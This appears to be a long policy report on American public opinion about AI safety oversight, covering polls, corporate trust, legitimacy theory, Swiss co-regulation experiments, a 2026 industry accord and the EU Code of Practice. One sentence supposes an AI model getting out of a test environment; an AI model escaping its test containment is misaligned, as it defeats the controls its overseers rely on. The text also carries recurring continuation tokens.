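Optional government review, which lost by 43 points, fairly describes the testing agreements that some companies have with government bodies. Many voters evidently approve of the current partnership even though they would prefer a law. In a separate question in the full questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 59% supported the government's existing work with companies to test models before release, and 23% opposed it. The question included one argument for such testing and one against.

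The 24% result for company-led standards is only partly relevant to the accord, because firms in that option judged for themselves whether they met their own standards. The accord adds an external auditor and a board committee, so it might have scored higher, although telling respondents that the audits could stay private might have lowered its score.

Half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred mandatory review, compared with 65% of all voters. Younger voters were also less worried about AI in general. Estimates for single age groups are much less precise than those for the whole sample.

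### Why the same public gives such different answers

People readily agree with a proposal when the question offers no alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Respondents weren't told that such a switch might be expensive or impossible to build, so they had little reason to say no. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) also found high support for a single proposal, with 89% in favor of making companies disclose their safety tests.

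Some statements also combine two claims, which makes it hard to reject only one. The institute asked voters whether they agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure that someone deals with it. A voter who accepts the risk but would rather leave it to engineers has no suitable answer. The 84% who agreed probably include some of these voters.

Mentioning a drawback in a poll question helps only if respondents consider it a drawback. Quinnipiac told respondents that independent standards might slow development, but in the same poll 47% wanted to slow the development of powerful AI and another 30% wanted to pause it. Most respondents may therefore have seen slower development as a second benefit of the standards.

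Support for the ban in the institute's survey depended heavily on the alternative. The same voters considered essentially the same ban twice, and 63% preferred it to no regulation but only 21% preferred it to required safeguards. About two-thirds of its support in the first case came from people who wanted something done and had no milder option. A voluntary pledge might also gain support if the only alternative were no promise at all, which is arguably the real choice while Congress is deadlocked. The survey did not test this, because it always paired voluntary review or company standards with a stronger government role.

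Offering an alternative doesn't always produce a close result, though. Government-led standards beat company-led ones by 38 points in the institute's survey, while government beat firms by about 5 points in direct contests in the seven-country experiment. Several differences between the two probably contribute:

- The institute's question was about nothing else, while respondents in the experiment also had to weigh safety against innovation, which they cared about more.
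- In the experiment the firms' option was still a regulation. In the institute's survey it meant companies marking their own work.
- The experiment had no "not sure" button. People without an opinion had to guess, and guesses pull the result towards an even split.
- The experiment included three countries where people had no clear preference for government, or leaned the other way.

Careless answers explain little of the difference. About 39% of respondents in the experiment failed the attention check, but those who passed had only slightly stronger preferences.

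### Longer menus

When pollsters offer several possible overseers, respondents are divided. Just Capital, an organisation that studies what the public expects of companies, asked 1,000 American adults on August 18, 2026 who should be responsible for monitoring AI safety. *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that the largest share, 23%, chose a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration. Another 18% chose an industry coalition, 13% an international board of industry experts and 11% an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress, while 20% weren't sure.

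*Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, Just Capital's web summary of the survey, mistakenly attributes the 23% to people who use AI every day. The full report gives it as the figure for all adults, and the summary's other numbers support this. The same sentence gives 18% for an industry coalition, which the summary later lists as the figure for everyone, compared with 29% for daily users.

No overseer came near a majority, in large part because of the options respondents were given. The three bodies made up of industry leaders or experts drew 42% between them, well ahead of the federal agency, and may have split the same supporters. These figures don't establish that Americans prefer industry. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the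 president. Fox News described voters as divided, but 61% had chosen some part of government.

It may also be wrong to make people pick one overseer. In a later Fox News poll, voters could give a great deal of responsibility to more than one body. According to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 54% gave it to the technology industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states. Some voters must have named both industry and government, a view closer to co-regulation than to self-regulation or a purely public regulator.

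A government agency can also poll far above 23%. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" presumably appealed to people who trust neither party on AI, who made up about four in ten adults in the Associated Press-NORC poll.

### Sponsors and unfamiliar subjects

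Some of the pollsters have an interest in the results. Axios describes the AI Policy Institute as favouring a cautious approach to deploying AI. The institute publishes the full wording of its questions, so readers can check whether they are loaded, and most of its policy questions include an objection or an alternative. Its views are more likely to affect the results through its choice of alternatives. A sponsor with the opposite view could have asked people to choose between a slow federal licensing office and a company audit by independent experts, and the result might have been much closer. The Reuters/Ipsos and ABC polls also found majorities who wanted more from government, so the direction of the institute's findings is more trustworthy than the size of its margins.

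Just Capital sells companies a service that compares what they disclose about AI with what the public expects, so it benefits if executives believe that disclosure builds trust. This gives it no obvious reason to favour a particular overseer. However, its sample came from an online survey whose respondents were not chosen at random, and Just Capital gives no margin of error.

Party loyalty affects the answers too. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) uses a February 2026 survey to compare the parties' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support the government's existing testing work (65% to 56%), while Democrats were more likely to support government-led standards in general (67% to 61%). People judging a government programme may partly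 be judging whoever is in office, so after an election a partnership could lose one party's support and gain the other's even if its tests stayed the same.

Many respondents also know little about the subject. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March, 22% had heard, read or seen little or nothing about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions, such as which of several names was an AI company, and only 23% of their 14,239 respondents got all three right. Presumably far fewer could explain how an external audit differs from a government test.

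Those who answered all three questions correctly favoured government over firms more strongly than the rest. Frequent users of AI seem to lean the other way, since 29% of daily users in the Just Capital survey chose an industry coalition. But daily users were also more likely than average to support pausing or slowing development (78% to 72%), so they don't seem to want companies to do as they like. They may trust AI companies' expertise more than they trust them to show restraint.

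Even the modest preference for government in the seven-country experiment developed partly during the survey. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the order of the three topics. The preference for government was 4 points larger in the second topic respondents saw than in the first, and 3 points larger in the third than in the first. Since it averaged only about 3 points across all three, respondents must have started with almost no preference. They may have become warier of firms as they read about the risks, or they may have needed practice before they noticed who was writing the rules. Many seem to have formed their opinion while taking the survey, and different background reading might have led them to a different one.

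## How a company's standing affects belief in its promises

When a developer announces that it has tested whether a new model could help with biological weapons, hardly any voter can repeat the test. Most people can only decide whether they trust the company to test properly and report the result truthfully. Americans tend not to, but their distrust explains less than one might expect about who wants regulation.

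### Judging the company instead of the model

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. In the model, this willingness depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. For a safety promise, it depends on whether people think the company is competent to run the tests, cares about anyone besides itself, and tells the truth.

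Americans give AI companies more credit for competence than for good motives or honesty. In May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults which statements about American AI companies they agreed with (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). While 24% agreed that the companies are innovative and their technology impressive, only 13% agreed that they sincerely want to limit the harm their products might do, and 13% that they are upfront about limitations and risks. 12% called the companies' leaders credible and trustworthy.

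The last figure looks worse than it is, because even the most popular positive statement on the list got only 31%. Only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither view of the leaders. More direct questions can get much more negative answers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders.

Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate even with those they distrust, as long as somebody will punish cheating. This is a good argument for outside checks and legal penalties, since they make a company's character matter less.

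People also differ in how readily they trust strangers, and this matters most when they know nothing about the other party. According to Laughlin, around three quarters of Americans don't know or have no opinion of brands such as Anthropic and xAI. How these people react to a promise from either company may depend mostly on how they feel about big business or about whoever presents the promise.

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) included an experiment on how a politician's name affects support for a proposal. Half of the 1,690 adults read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. The others read that "a Senator" had proposed it. Support was 69% without the name and 64% with it, a difference only slightly larger than chance would be likely to produce in samples of this size. Among Republicans, support fell from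 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). A disliked developer's name might similarly reduce belief in a safety promise, but the survey varied only the politician's name.

### Where the right to a political role comes from

Someone could trust a company to keep its word and still object to the company deciding what is safe. Corporate legitimacy, the general belief that a company's conduct is proper and fits society's norms, has to include acceptance of the company's role in that decision as well as trust in its word.

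Palazzo and Scherer (2006), in *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*, argue that companies used to gain legitimacy almost automatically by obeying national law and following customs that most people shared. The public broadly accepted that profit-seeking benefits everyone, and social problems were the government's job. But large companies now operate across countries with conflicting laws and values, and some of them do work that once belonged to governments, such as setting minimum labour and environmental standards. Even within one country, people share fewer assumptions than before. A practice can therefore lose acceptance quickly. For example, American companies had moved to offshore tax havens with little objection until the attacks of September 11, 2001 made such moves look unpatriotic.

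On this account, a company that exercises political power has to earn moral legitimacy through public deliberation. It must give reasons for what it does, listen to critics, and change course when they have the better argument. Lobbying and public relations don't count, and Palazzo and Scherer warn that both may increase public indignation. A developer that sets its own risk threshold, as the Seoul commitments allow, would have to do more than publish it. It would have to defend the threshold to the people who bear the risk and be prepared to lower it.

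Research on how people form such judgments gives the theory some support. *Legitimacy Judgment Formation as Deliberation*, which draws on experiments about corporate tax avoidance, argues that discussion with others, in person or on social media, helps shape whether people consider a company's conduct proper. But Palazzo and Scherer concede that discussion has limits. Activists may stay away because they expect the company's power to decide the outcome, and some conflicts over values allow no compromise. For example, a lower risk threshold won't win over someone who thinks nobody should build superhuman AI.

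Hussain and Moriarty (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, object that this model was supposed to make companies answer to the public, but instead lets them join the bodies that hold others to account, although nobody elected them. Their objection is to companies' motives rather than to unequal power. They argue that a company under competitive pressure will keep arguing for whatever makes it more money, so limiting its influence, for instance by capping its votes, would not make it suited to the job. They would remove companies from policymaking and leave it to groups that represent people's political views.

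Palazzo and Scherer's case for giving companies a political role depends largely on whether a government could make the rules instead. They were writing mainly about global business, where there is no world state to do so. Their case is weaker for the September 2026 accord, which American companies signed with an American president while Congress had the power to legislate. It gets stronger the longer Congress fails to legislate, and for risks that cross borders.

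### Suspicion of the industry's proposals

Many Americans share the worry about motive. In a Verasight survey, 43% said the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were designed primarily to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were designed primarily to protect the public. 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% weren't sure. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53% saying the proposals were designed primarily to benefit the companies.

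These answers concern proposed regulations, which don't raise quite the same suspicion as voluntary commitments. The self-interested option described companies shaping the rules to favour established firms and block competitors, which a pledge that binds only its signatories can't easily do. But a pledge is easy to sign, which gives people a different reason to doubt it.

Of the same respondents, 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, 15% wanted the companies to have it, and 35% were unsure. Verasight found nearly equal support for the government among Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%).

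Far more respondents were unsure when the question was more specific. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. The question concerned an ongoing dispute in which the government had imposed export controls to keep foreign nationals away from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality (Internet Governance Project, 2026). The 56% had no opinion about this dispute, but many of them may have had a view on who should judge AI safety in general.

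People who choose the government do not necessarily trust it. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), 74% of Americans did not trust the federal government to act in society's interest. Morning Consult found that respondents trusted the federal government less than they trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly. Net trust, the share who said each could be trusted minus the share who said it could not, was −28 for the federal government and −14 for AI companies.

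AI companies have a poor reputation, but some other industries have a worse one. In the Verasight survey, 27% said AI companies do more good than harm and 37% said the reverse. Pharmaceutical companies (35% to 31%) and banks (38% to 20%) did better, oil and gas companies (25% to 40%) slightly worse, and social media companies (16% to 51%) much worse.

### Differences between brands, users and years

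The companies that signed the accord differ in public standing. Morning Consult measures a brand's net trust as the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it. Laughlin reports that between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust rose 6 points for Google's Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic, but fell 2.2 for OpenAI, 5 for Meta AI and 5.5 for xAI. Among Americans who had heard of xAI, 37% distrusted it, making it the fifth most distrusted of the 3,198 brands Morning Consult tracks. The same safety promise might therefore persuade more people if it came from Google than from xAI. This is an inference, because the data measure general trust in the brands.

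People who don't use AI differ from users mainly in having fewer opinions. For any given brand, the share with no view is roughly 20 points higher among non-users. Trust doesn't reliably rise with use. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, but average net trust in ten leading AI brands peaked at about 12 in October 2025 and had fallen to 8.5 by April. In Japan, use and trust rose together. It's unclear from these figures whether people come to trust a product by using it or use it because they already trust it. The figures also don't compare heavy users with light ones, though daily users in Just Capital's August survey were more willing than others to let an industry coalition monitor safety.

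Trust in businesses that use AI, rather than build it, has followed a similar course. The share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 (Gallup, 2025), then slipped to 27% (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30, that share dropped from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%.

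Politics can override people's general attitude to the AI industry. In April 2026, average net trust in AI brands was about 18 among Republicans and 7.4 among Democrats. But in June, with their own party running the government, only 9% of Republicans trusted Anthropic over the government to judge Anthropic's model, while 38% trusted the government.

### What might change the perceived motive

A company's conduct reveals something about its motives only if a sincere company and a self-interested one would behave differently. In terms of probability,

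odds of sincerity after an action = odds before × (chance that a sincere company would do it ÷ chance that a self-interested one would).

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is sincere, which is odds of 1 to 4. The developer then delays a profitable model over a safety concern. If the voter believes that 60% of sincere companies would do this but only 20% of self-interested ones would, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the voter instead believes that 50% of self-interested companies would also delay the model, because delays are good publicity, the estimate rises only to about 23%.

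The AI Policy Institute notes that in April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of defenders. Anthropic presumably gave up sales by doing so, which is some evidence of sincerity, but the restriction also drew attention to how powerful the model was. The suspension in June is much weaker evidence of motive because it followed a government order. Anthropic's net trust rose slightly in the year to April 2026, but the restriction had barely begun by the end of that period. It is unclear whether the restriction persuaded anyone, and most Americans had no opinion of the company.

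An AI executive who calls the company's own product dangerous might be making an admission that drives customers away. The same warning might also advertise the product or help win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The polling doesn't show which interpretation people hold, but it suggests that warnings haven't earned the industry a reputation for candour, since 33% of Laughlin's respondents agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that messaging will help much. In remarks that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that actually curing cancer would win back trust, and that promising to cure it sounds deceptive to most people. This is his opinion, and he has an obvious interest in the matter.

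**Political spending.** Palazzo and Scherer's theory predicts that lobbying will make people more suspicious. Consistent with this, 30% of Morning Consult's respondents said AI companies have too much influence, and 43% in the Verasight survey saw self-interest behind the industry's proposals. Both results are also consistent with a general dislike of large companies. A proper test would tell a random half of respondents about a company's donations and compare their answers with everyone else's. Neither survey did this. The test should also vary what the money supports, since a company that funds a campaign for stricter rules on itself could look either public-spirited or keen to shut out competitors.

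In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after negotiations over the terms for using its models broke down. A photograph in the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) shows a display that protesters put up near the Capitol against OpenAI's decision on working with the Pentagon. OpenAI's net trust fell slightly over the year and Anthropic's rose slightly, but many other things happened to both companies in that time. Refusing a military contract may well raise trust in a company among some voters and lower it among others.

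Any effect of a planned share sale on belief in a company's promises is entirely conjecture, because neither Verasight's questions nor Morning Consult's statements covered it. A company about to sell shares to the public has a reason to hide safety problems that would lower the price. But it also has to make disclosures to investors, who can sue if these are false, and that could make its statements more believable than an ordinary press release.

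### Distrust and the demand for regulation

In the seven-country survey that contained their experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as risky, or knew more about it, were more likely to want regulation. Trust may not predict support for regulation because people can trust a company and still want oversight, as many airline passengers want safety inspectors, and because some people who distrust companies don't expect any better from officials.

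Trust did affect who respondents wanted to write the rules. Those with high trust in technology firms preferred government only slightly, and less strongly than those with low trust. A company that repaired its reputation might therefore gain more acceptance for a role in rule-making without reducing the demand for rules.

Earlier American evidence points the other way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a nationally representative 2023 survey that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. These restrictions included slowing AI development and banning advanced systems, which go much further than a general statement that AI "requires regulation". Someone who trusts the companies could easily accept regulation and oppose a ban.

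The seven-country result also has two technical weaknesses. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who saw similar levels of risk in AI. If distrusting the companies makes AI seem more dangerous, and that makes people want regulation, the comparison leaves out this effect. They also asked about trust only after the experiment, and the experiment may have changed some answers.

Their analysis compares people within each country, so it leaves out differences between countries, and there the simple story does rather well. Six of the seven countries also appear in Morning Consult's figures for ChatGPT:

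| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Preferred author of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 72.5 | 4.8 | No significant preference |
| Brazil | 55.5 | 5.3 | Firms, slightly |
| South Africa | 50.2 | 5.1 | No significant preference |
| Germany | 21.8 | 5.3 | Government |
| United States | 18.0 | 5.4 | Government |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 | 5.5 | Government |

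The three countries that trust ChatGPT least are the three that prefer government, and they also support regulation slightly more. But six countries is a very small sample, and these three are also the richest, so the capacity of their governments might explain the pattern just as well.

Among age groups in the United States, more suspicion of the industry's motives did not go with stronger support for mandatory disclosure. In the same Verasight survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to see self-interest in the industry's proposals, but only 47% of them strongly supported making companies disclose safety tests, compared with 63% of those aged 65 and over.

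## Who writes the terms

People who distrust AI companies might still accept safety rules that the companies helped to write, as long as somebody else helped too. Most surveys about AI can't test this because respondents have to choose between government and industry. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, for instance, either governments or firms wrote the rules, never both. The most detailed evidence on shared drafting comes from Switzerland and concerns fossil-fuel investments and pesticides.

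### What Swiss voters wanted

*Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) surveyed 1,941 voting-age Swiss citizens between November 20 and December 10, 2019. It randomly assigned each respondent to one of two problems, either climate-damaging investments by the financial sector or the overuse of pesticides on farms. Respondents read extracts from newspaper coverage and learned that the national government had set a target, such as cutting investment in fossil-fuel companies by 70% by 2050. They then chose between two plans for reaching the target, and repeated the task four times with new pairs.

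The plans varied in four features. "NGOs" are non-governmental organisations, here mainly environmental groups.

| Feature | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the measures | Firms only | Chosen 32% of the time |
| | Parliament only | 43% |
| | Firms and NGOs | 52% |
| | Firms and parliament | 53% |
| | NGOs and parliament | 55% |
| | Firms, NGOs and parliament | 65% |
| How firms report progress | Public report | 13 points above a confidential report |
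| Who monitors the reports | Nobody | 37% |
| | NGOs only | 50% |
| | Federal administration only | 52% |
| | Both | 60% |
| When binding rules follow if firms miss the target | By 2045 | 5 points above no rules at all |
| | By 2035 | 12 points above |
| | By 2025 | 18 points above |

Parliament alone beat firms alone by 11 points, which fits the AI surveys. But every combination of two groups beat parliament alone, even firms and NGOs, a pairing with no elected body. A poll with only "government" and "industry" as options would have missed the most popular answer.

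The government set the target in every plan, so elected officials had made the main political decision before anyone else took part. Respondents were choosing who should work out the measures. The companies that signed the September 2026 accord also helped set its aims, and a Swiss plan that let firms set the target alone would presumably have scored below 32%.

Some features could make up for others. The least popular combinations won about 10% of the time and the most popular about 90%. For each type of decision-maker, one of the three most popular plans kept firms' reports confidential, but that plan also included monitors and binding rules by 2025 if firms failed. People may therefore tolerate some secrecy when outsiders check the firms and binding rules will soon follow if the firms fail.

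The results for finance and pesticides differed only slightly, although the two problems involve different industries and costs. This makes it more likely that the same preferences hold elsewhere, but AI is a harder case than either because nobody can measure AI safety the way regulators can count tonnes of pesticide. Swiss citizens are also more used to judging policies than most people, because they vote on them directly.

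Respondents also said which plan in each pair would work better and which better reflected what society wants. Both answers followed much the same pattern as their choices. People valued wide participation for its fairness and also expected it to produce better results, so input and output legitimacy rose together.

Respondents disagreed more about NGOs. Those most worried about the environment wanted NGOs to take part in decisions and monitoring, while those least worried preferred plans without them. An AI safety campaign group would probably divide people in the same way, so a government that invites one to take part might gain some supporters and lose others.

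### Shared drafting, shared blame

Kolcava and colleagues measured a drawback of wide participation in a second experiment on the same people. Everyone read about the same plan, which included public reports, monitoring by the federal administration, and binding rules by 2030 if results were poor. In one version, a broad majority in parliament had adopted the plan directly, while in the other, the majority had first appointed a commission of business and NGO representatives and then adopted its proposal. The researchers then randomly told respondents that the plan had met or missed its target, and asked them to name up to three actors they held responsible.

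The share of respondents who named parliament was about 5 percentage points lower when the commission had written the plan. The drop was similar for success and failure, and for finance and pesticides. Some respondents read a statement about how the process affected accountability, but this made no significant difference, perhaps because people had already worked it out.

The trade-off matters because voters can remove a member of parliament but not a bank or an environmental group. If voters blame a failed policy on a commission, they have less reason to punish the politicians who adopted it, and those politicians have less reason to fix the policy. Participation can increase support for a policy at the start while making it harder to correct later.

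A drop of 5 points is modest, and parliament voted on the plan in both versions. The loss might be larger when a legislature never votes, as with the accord, but the experiment didn't test this. Some politicians may see shared blame as an advantage.

### The accord's authors

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took part in the American debate before anyone drafted the accord. In mid-August 2026 he raised concerns with Trump about a proposed national AI regulator, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. Both options still under discussion were forms of industry self-regulation.

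The week before the signing, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that the two discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles the large companies could agree on, and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump. Huang helped gather support. Gold first reported this for Semafor the day after the signing, based on one source whose account two others confirmed.

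*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the account to Politico and described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. The government therefore had some part in drafting it, but the first draft came from the head of a company the accord covers.

The guest list for the lunch was almost as narrow. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) names 31 people who were due to attend. Of these, 19 were executives or investors and 12 were from government, including Trump. Johnson was the only member of Congress. The list includes no Democratic politician, academic, trade unionist, campaigner or independent model tester.

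The table had 34 places, according to The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump’s AI luncheon reveals who has the President’s ear*, so a few guests may be missing from the list. The list also doesn't show who saw the draft beforehand. But the only people Stan and NDTV mention as involved in the drafting are executives and Republican officials.

The choice of author may have affected the accord's content. In mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower development of new models and for regulation of every American frontier developer, with outside audits and evaluators working permanently inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit such evaluators, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, as Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports. Huang and Zuckerberg, by contrast, had played down concerns about runaway AI, according to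 AP. The accord includes an external auditor but doesn't mention slowing down or embedded evaluators.

The leaders of three of the six signatories had publicly supported stronger measures than the ones their companies agreed to. Trump said on the day of the signing that he would never stifle AI's growth, and he might have rejected a draft that called for a slowdown, so Zuckerberg and Huang may not be the reason the terms were weaker.

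Critics attacked the process as well as the text. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, complained of "another closed-door meeting", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that the signatories had in effect agreed not to give the public a voice. Clarke is in the opposition party and Marcus has criticised the industry for years, so their reactions are weak evidence of what most voters think.

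### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union invited far more people to help with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which tells developers how they can comply with the AI Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models.

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversaw the process, asked for participants on July 30, 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on September 30, including developers, businesses that build on their models, civil society groups, academics and independent experts. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the subjects of the four working groups as transparency and copyright, assessing serious risks, technical ways of reducing those risks, and how companies govern them.

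The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the working groups, and these chairs wrote the text. They published a first draft on November 14, 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The working groups met the following week, and participants could comment aloud, question the chairs and answer polls. A second draft followed, then a third, which was open to written comments until March 30, 2025. Representatives of the member states also took part. The final Code came out on July 10, ten weeks after its planned date of May 2, as Jackson (2025) notes in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*.

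Such a large membership can be mostly symbolic. If 1,000 people were divided evenly among four groups, a two-hour meeting would give each person less than 30 seconds to speak. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, thirteen experts drew up the Code. They had to turn everyone's comments into one text. An expert can dismiss a suggestion as technically unworkable, and a consumer group may find that hard to dispute. The AI Office chose the experts, so its influence went well beyond organising meetings.

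Developers had better access than other participants. The European Commission invited them to extra workshops with the chairs in each drafting round because the Code was addressed mainly to them. It promised to share minutes with the other participants, who could then learn roughly what the developers had said but could not respond during the workshops.

The 65% support for the most inclusive plans in the Swiss experiment may not apply to the Code, because NGOs were among the decision-makers in that experiment, while in Europe they could comment on a text that others wrote. It's also unclear whether the way the Code was developed makes Europeans more willing to accept it, since no known survey has measured this.

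Both industry and civil society criticized the Code. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that civil society groups wanted companies to disclose more about their use of copyrighted material, while industry doubted that this was feasible. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the experts found a fair balance, since a group that wants more has reason to complain about any text.

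### What signing the Code does

A developer that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under the AI Act as one that signs, but must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An official European technical standard would go further than the Code by giving companies that follow it a presumption of compliance, as the European AI Office (2024) explained in its call for participants.

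On August 1, 2025, the Commission confirmed the Code as an official way to comply. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation has some basis if refusing means much more legal work and risk for a company, although Meta's refusal shows that a large company can choose to accept both.

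About 26 companies were among the first to sign. A later version of the European Commission's list has 21, with xAI listed separately for its one chapter. The large developers behaved quite differently towards the Code and the accord:

| Company | EU Code | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed one chapter of three | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed, after its chief executive drafted it |
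| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Attended the lunch but did not sign |

Meta refused to sign the Code, which independent experts wrote, but signed the accord written by its own chief executive. This is consistent with companies preferring terms they control, but the Code is also much more demanding, so Meta might have refused it whoever wrote it. That explanation is harder to apply to Amazon and Microsoft, which accepted the Code but not the less demanding accord, perhaps because only the Code offered a legal benefit.

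### The case for a small group

Small groups work faster. The accord was signed days after the state dinner, while the Code was published over eleven months after the call for participants. AI companies were disclosing one incident after another in September 2026, and a process as slow as the European one, started that month, would not have produced a text until August 2027.

Companies also know things that outsiders don't. Kolcava and colleagues cite research arguing that firms usually understand the effects of their business better than regulators do, and that the profit motive leads them to cheap and effective solutions. In AI, some of this knowledge is dangerous to share. A developer could hardly explain to 1,000 participants exactly how its model got out of a test environment, or which questions led it to give useful advice on growing a pathogen.

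These are good reasons to let a few people write a first draft in an emergency, but weaker reasons to leave everyone else out. Much of the accord's speed came from putting off the difficult parts. The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that it leaves terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. The companies also have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. By then the accord will have taken about four months, which is still faster than the Code, but each company will have its own standards.

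Only particular facts need to be secret, not the whole text. The European Commission held its first workshop for developers under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, and promised the other participants a summary. A government could similarly show dangerous test results to a few vetted outsiders. It could still debate in public who should audit the companies and what happens after a failed audit, because people can discuss both questions without knowing how to make a pathogen.

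Secrecy can also discourage companies from joining. When the White House decided not to publish its framework for voluntary model reviews, some in the industry worried that firms it hadn't briefed wouldn't take part because they knew too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

The White House named only the six companies and its own officials as participants in the December meeting on deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Those who wrote the accord could still have opened its later stages, such as this meeting, to other people.

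## Outside checks and the record of kept promises

Suppose a developer promises to protect the weights of its most powerful model from theft. A voter has good reason to believe the promise only if it is specific enough to test, the company discloses what it has done, an outsider checks, the public learns the result, and the company fixes any problems the outsider finds. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

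Each step can fail. A promise of "robust security" is too vague to test. A company may say little about its security because the details would help thieves, or because it has little to report. A checker who depends on the company for income may go easy on it, and the company may keep a harsh audit private. A company that misses its own standard can lower it. The leading AI companies do best at disclosure and much worse at independent checking, and several have rewritten their most important promises.

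### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on how well their own publications showed that they had kept their commitments. The paper turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

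The commitment on weights has three indicators. Anthropic's results show how the scoring works:

| Indicator | What the company had to show in public | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | Security controls that specifically protect the weights | 1: it described two-party controls and other measures |
| Insider threats | A programme to detect threats from its own staff | 1: its safety framework mentions one |
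| Limited access | Only staff who need the weights for their job can reach them | 0: it described access controls, but not specifically for weights |

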